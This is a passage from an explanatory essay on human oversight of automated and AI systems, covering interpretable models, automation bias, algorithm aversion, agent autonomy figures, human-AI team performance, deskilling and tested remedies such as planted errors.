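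### Rudin's case for simple models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people shouldn't need such explanations when the stakes are high (*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, 2019). An explanation of a complicated model is often a second, simpler model that imitates the first. The simpler model can't match the original every time, because if it did, we could use it instead. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it gives the wrong account of one decision in ten, and a person affected by a decision can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

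She also disputes that simple models must be less accurate. For tables of data with meaningful entries, such as age or income, she finds that a well-made simple model is often about as accurate as a complicated one. Her best-known example predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. These rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts that can draw on more than 130 pieces of information. A defendant can apply the rules in a minute and notice if the court has the wrong number of offences on file.

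This argument applies well to welfare agencies, whose data mostly come in tables, but much less well to systems that take in photographs or ordinary language. Rudin and her colleagues have built image classifiers that show which training pictures a new picture resembles, but nobody has a model that is simple enough to read and can do what GPT-6 Astra does.

A readable rule can also be a bad one. Anyone reading the re-arrest rules can see that they treat young men more harshly than young women, and Robodebt's division by 26 was simpler than anything Rudin proposes. Seeing how a model works also doesn't guarantee that people will catch its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate the prices of New York flats with help from a model. People who could see the workings of a simple model were better at predicting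 its estimates than people who couldn't. But they were worse at correcting the model when it made a large error on an unusual flat, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

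## Whether people trust automated systems too much or too little

In most of the failures described so far, people relied on a machine too much. Psychologists have also found people relying on machines too little, and some researchers think people's working conditions matter more than how much they trust the machine.

### A good record and a fluent answer

The argument that people trust automated systems more than their reliability justifies starts from Bainbridge's observation that people stop monitoring a system that keeps working. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, describes a radiologist who gradually stops evaluating the scans and starts confirming what the AI system has flagged.

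In experiments, people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied, according to a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026).

Language models can also persuade people by writing well. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

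### Abandoning a better forecaster

Other researchers compare the machine with the person who would otherwise do the job, and find that people often reject the better of the two. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five experiments with about 2,400 people. In three, participants forecast how well business students had done compared with their classmates, and a statistical model did the same from the same application data, such as test scores and work experience. Some participants first watched the model make 15 forecasts and learned the true results, some made 15 forecasts themselves, some did both and some did neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own.

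The model's forecasts were more accurate than people's every time. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the student task, and 90% to 97% larger in a second task about airline passengers. But in all four experiments that made the comparison, people who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. Most of those who saw both sets of forecasts had seen the model do better, and they were still among the least likely to choose it. Seeing the model make mistakes lowered confidence in it in all four experiments, while seeing a person make mistakes lowered confidence in the person in only one. Dietvorst and colleagues call this algorithm aversion.

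Abandoning the model cost participants money, but the mistake was understandable. In the first experiment, a forecast earned $1 if it came within 5 percentiles of the truth. Over ten forecasts the model earned $1.78 on average and the participants $1.38, so the model missed that range more than eight times out of ten. Participants had to notice that it was still more accurate than they were. Users of a system that is right 99% of the time rarely see an error. People seem to respond to the errors they see, which would explain why they abandon a mediocre model that outperforms them but become less watchful with an excellent one that occasionally fails badly.

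Anthropic claimed in February 2026 that its models can handle more autonomy as AI agents than users give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Yet the median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

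Anthropic acknowledges that the two time measures aren't directly comparable, because METR's measures how long a person would need, not how long the model runs. A 50% success rate is also a poor reason to leave an agent alone. The staff figures could mean only that a better model needed less help. Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments show what people lost by rejecting the model. Anthropic has no such comparison, and it benefits when customers let agents do more.

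It has better evidence that most of agents' actions are fairly safe. In a sample of almost a million actions by customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. That is still about 8,000 actions, and Claude itself classified the sample.

### Blaming the conditions of work

A third group of researchers would change the job rather than the worker's attitude. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn and colleagues argue that the user, the system's design and the organization together determine whether anyone catches an error. They cite the British Post Office, whose faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. The Post Office preferred to believe that hundreds of them were thieves, which a researcher quoted in their report blames on management rather than technology.

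Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also compare two American weapons systems. The Army generally relied on the automation in its Patriot missile system, while the Navy relied more on the crew's judgment when using its AEGIS combat system. In 2003, failures in the Patriot's tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, note that the established practice was to use the automatic settings by default. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin say that AEGIS had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Less trust in the system might have prevented the Patriot accidents, but the *Vincennes* crew may have needed more, so a general instruction to trust machines more or less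 would not have prevented both disasters.

Lavender might also fit this view. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike were probably wrong, and say the system's use reflected how much uncertainty commanders accepted. If they are right, training individual officers to be more sceptical would have changed little.

Research on working conditions gives this position some support. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, earlier studies found that complex tasks and time pressure may increase overreliance, and that making people accountable to others reduces it. But conditions can't be the whole explanation, because many of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants chose badly even though they had a simple task and a financial reason to choose well.

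### Does knowing about AI help?

Horowitz and Kahn tested whether people who know more about AI rely on it more sensibly. They surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had up to ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds, they could then change their answer after receiving advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described as either extensively tested or still in training.

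Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one score. People with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with somewhat higher scores and fell to 16% for those with the highest scores. The researchers interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. In their view, beginners distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and experts know when to question it.

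The drop at the top of the curve is less certain than it looks because it depends on relatively few people. Three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Participants could also have good reason to change an answer. They got only 53% of the practice rounds right, when guessing would have given 50%, so it made sense to listen to an adviser described as extensively tested. They could not know that the researchers had made the advice right or wrong at random, regardless of how the adviser was described.

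Participants with above-average trust in AI considered whether the algorithm had been extensively tested, but those with less trust mostly didn't. Publishing test results may therefore do little to help organizations persuade the people most reluctant to use a system.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Army's West Point academy and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI advice was wrong in an easy round, the cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8% of the time and the others about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores. The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training.

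This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that military training caused the difference. The cadets were all at an American academy and took the test in 2025, while the others came from nine countries and took it in 2022. The cadets also got 77% right in practice, compared with 52% for the others, and the adjustment may not fully account for that gap.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time. That would be strong evidence of algorithm aversion, but the figure is doubtful because it seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer, so keeping that answer wasn't a rejection. The cadets played five easy rounds each, and four of the nine versions of a round involved AI advice, so about 524 easy rounds included advice. The percentages are out of 516, which is nearly all of them.

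### Following advice that fits a stereotype

People's average reliance on automated advice can hide differences in whose cases they check. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for "selective adherence", their term for following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. Their three experiments in the Netherlands had 605, 904 and 1,345 participants.

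None of the three experiments found that people followed an algorithm more than a human expert giving the same advice. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The third experiment, with civil servants, did not find this pattern. It took place shortly after the childcare benefit scandal, and the researchers suspect that officials had become more alert to discrimination.

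Selective adherence therefore remains a plausible risk among officials, although this study did not find it in them. It would be hard to detect with the usual measures. Suppose reviewers reject 60% of wrong fraud flags on Dutch families and 20% of those on immigrant families. If both groups receive the same number of wrong flags, the overall catch rate is 40%, but immigrant families face twice as many uncorrected errors. An agency would notice this only if it calculated the catch rate separately for each group.

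### When a person and an AI system do better together

If people relied on AI systems only when they should, a person and a system together would usually do at least as well as either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments that had measured all three. They converted each result to a standard scale, roughly

g = (average score of the pair − average score of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation,

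with a small correction for small samples. The pairs did better than people alone, with g = 0.64, but worse than the better of the two partners, with g = −0.23. If scores follow a bell curve, the average pair outperformed about 74% of people working alone, but only about 41% of the results of the better partner.

| Type of experiment | Pair compared with the better partner (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
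| Choosing between options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as text or images | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| The person was better than the AI system | +0.46 |
| The AI system was better than the person | −0.54 |

In one study, people identified 55% of fake hotel reviews correctly and the AI system 73%, but together they managed only 69%. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, people got 81% right, the system again got 73%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the system.

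A little algebra shows how hard that judgement becomes as the machine improves. For yes-or-no questions, let q be the share of the system's recommendations that are right and r the share of those that the reviewer accepts. The catch rate d is again the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects. Reviewing improves accuracy only if the reviewer corrects more errors than he or she introduces:

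(1 − q)d > q(1 − r), or d ÷ (1 − r) > q ÷ (1 − q).

If a system is right 73% of the time, a reviewer must be 2.7 times as likely to overrule a wrong recommendation as a right one to avoid reducing overall accuracy. The ratio rises to 9 at 90% accuracy and 99 at 99%. Few people can tell wrong recommendations from right ones that well without information the system lacks.

This treats the two kinds of mistake as equally serious, as most accuracy measures do. If accepting a wrong recommendation does 100 times as much harm as overruling a right one, the required ratio at 99% accuracy falls from 99 to about 1. A reviewer can then be worth having even if they make decisions less accurate overall. The meta-analysis is a good reason not to add a reviewer to a routine task, but a much weaker reason to remove one from decisions about arrests or air strikes.

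The 2024 analysis covered experiments published up to June 2023, so most of the systems were older than today's chatbots. An update on generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*) covered 420 papers and found the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI system working alone. The two analyses use almost entirely different studies, so the larger loss in the update doesn't mean that people are getting worse at working with AI.

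AI agents found the papers for this update, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers, who study overreliance, evidently found it impractical to check everything themselves, so they checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage and had a second AI model check more. They describe their checks as small and acknowledge that models from different families can make similar mistakes.

### What people say and what they do

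Surveys suggest that people are wary of AI but often behave less cautiously. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie et al., 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Two thirds used AI regularly, although fewer than half were willing to trust it. Among employees who used it at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% had made mistakes in their work because of it.

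Programmers also use AI tools more than they say they trust them. In Stack Overflow's 2025 developer survey, 84% of respondents were using AI tools or planning to, but more distrusted the accuracy of the output (46%) than trusted it (33%). Anthropic reports that Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, and they approve nearly all of its permission prompts.

A programmer can reasonably use a tool they distrust, because they can run the code and see whether it works. The employees who skipped the check are harder to defend, though some may have been using AI for unimportant tasks. These groups also answered different questions, and someone who distrusts AI in general may have good reason to trust a particular program for a particular task. An organization that wants to know whether its staff rely on a system too much should measure how often they catch its errors,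 because asking them how much they trust it won't show this.

### Can overseers stay competent?

Even a well-motivated reviewer needs to know the work. Bainbridge warned that skills fade without use, and *The oversight paradox* makes the same argument about professionals who work with AI. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI may become worse at noticing what a contract has left out. The article presents no data, but researchers have begun to test the idea.

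The best-known study comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopies in late 2021. The software marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reports how often 19 experienced doctors, working without the software, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the centres introduced the software, and in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations in the three months after.

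A drop of six percentage points matters because doctors remove these growths to prevent cancer. But the study was observational, and the AI software wasn't the only thing that changed. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Even when they used the software in the second period, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, also below the original rate. Such software usually raises detection, so this suggests that something else had changed, perhaps the workload or the patients.

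Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill that each doctor had built over more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors may instead have become less attentive because they were used to the software pointing things out. That would still harm patients, but it might be easier to reverse. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to use the software or not for a year, then test them all without it.

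In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots' handling of the aircraft had held up fairly well despite little practice. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were, working out the next step and recognizing failures, which are the skills an overseer needs most.

People who have never learned the task may be in a worse position than those who are out of practice. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) report an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high school students. Those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly, but scored 17% worse than other students in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. These results give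 some experimental support to Bainbridge's worry about the next generation of operators, at least for school mathematics.

Regular unaided practice is the obvious remedy, and *The oversight paradox* recommends that employers require it, as airlines do with manual flying. Some of the risk falls on the people being served. If software helps doctors find growths, a doctor who practises without it is slightly more likely to miss one in a patient. Practising on simulators or old cases avoids this problem but takes time away from patients.

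### Remedies that researchers have tested

In a 2025 *AI and Society* review of 35 studies, Romeo and Conti looked for ways to reduce automation bias. According to a summary by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, the most effective designs make people think critically about the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can make misplaced trust more likely.

One way to make people engage is to ask for their own answer first. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, described in the previous section, this reduced overreliance, but it helped most with people who enjoy thinking hard. People may also still give up a correct answer once they see the machine's, as happened among the pathologists who estimated tumour cells and the participants in Horowitz and Kahn's survey, all of whom had answered first. The main drawback is that the reviewer has to do the whole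 task, so the system saves little time.

Making officials wait 30 seconds before seeing a recommendation would add about 167 hours of work for 20,000 Robodebt letters a week. That would take roughly five full-time staff, compared with about 570 for a one-hour check of each letter. The delay is less practical for an agent that takes ten actions per instruction, because it would add five minutes to each instruction. People can also spend the 30 seconds on something other than the decision.

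*Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024) tested a smaller obstacle, an extra button people had to press to see a language model's answer. People consulted the model less on topics with the button, and their accuracy hardly changed. But as an unintended side effect, their use of the model also changed on topics without the button.

Planted errors keep people alert when real ones are too rare to do so. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to find tools in images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The first two columns of this table show their results, and the last two apply them to 10,000 bags.

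| Bags containing a target | Targets missed | Targets in 10,000 bags | Missed in 10,000 bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 5,000 | 350 |
| 10% | 16% | 1,000 | 160 |
| 1% | 30% | 100 | 30 |

This is close to a direct measurement of how the catch rate d falls when there is less to catch. Going from 10% to 1% cut the number of targets by a factor of 10, but cut the number missed by a factor of only about 5. People's declining attention therefore offset only part of the gain from rarer errors. The task didn't involve automation, and an overseer who also trusts the machine may do worse.

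Airports already insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays their staff check. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding targets once they became rare again. The practice made people more willing to report a target, not better at telling targets from other objects, so it also led to more false alarms. Planted errors also take up reviewers' time, and a company must reliably remove them before they cause a real payment or arrest.

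Accountability also reduces automation bias, as De-Arteaga and colleagues note. It is easy to introduce, but it's only fair if the reviewer has the time and authority to do better. Otherwise, it creates another moral crumple zone. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards for the EU's AI Act should refer to the latest research on automation bias, which could let regulators ask for something more specific than awareness of the bias.

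Dividing a task between a person and a machine may work better than having both make the same decision. In their 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that pairs did better when each partner handled different parts of a task. They warn that this is only a correlation, and their 2024 analysis had just three experiments with a fixed division of labour. Dividing the work also changes oversight, because nobody checks the parts the machine does alone.

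People who trust a good system too little may use it more if they have some control over its output. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and that they forecast better as a result. How much they could adjust the forecasts made little difference, so a company could reassure its users with a control that does almost nothing.
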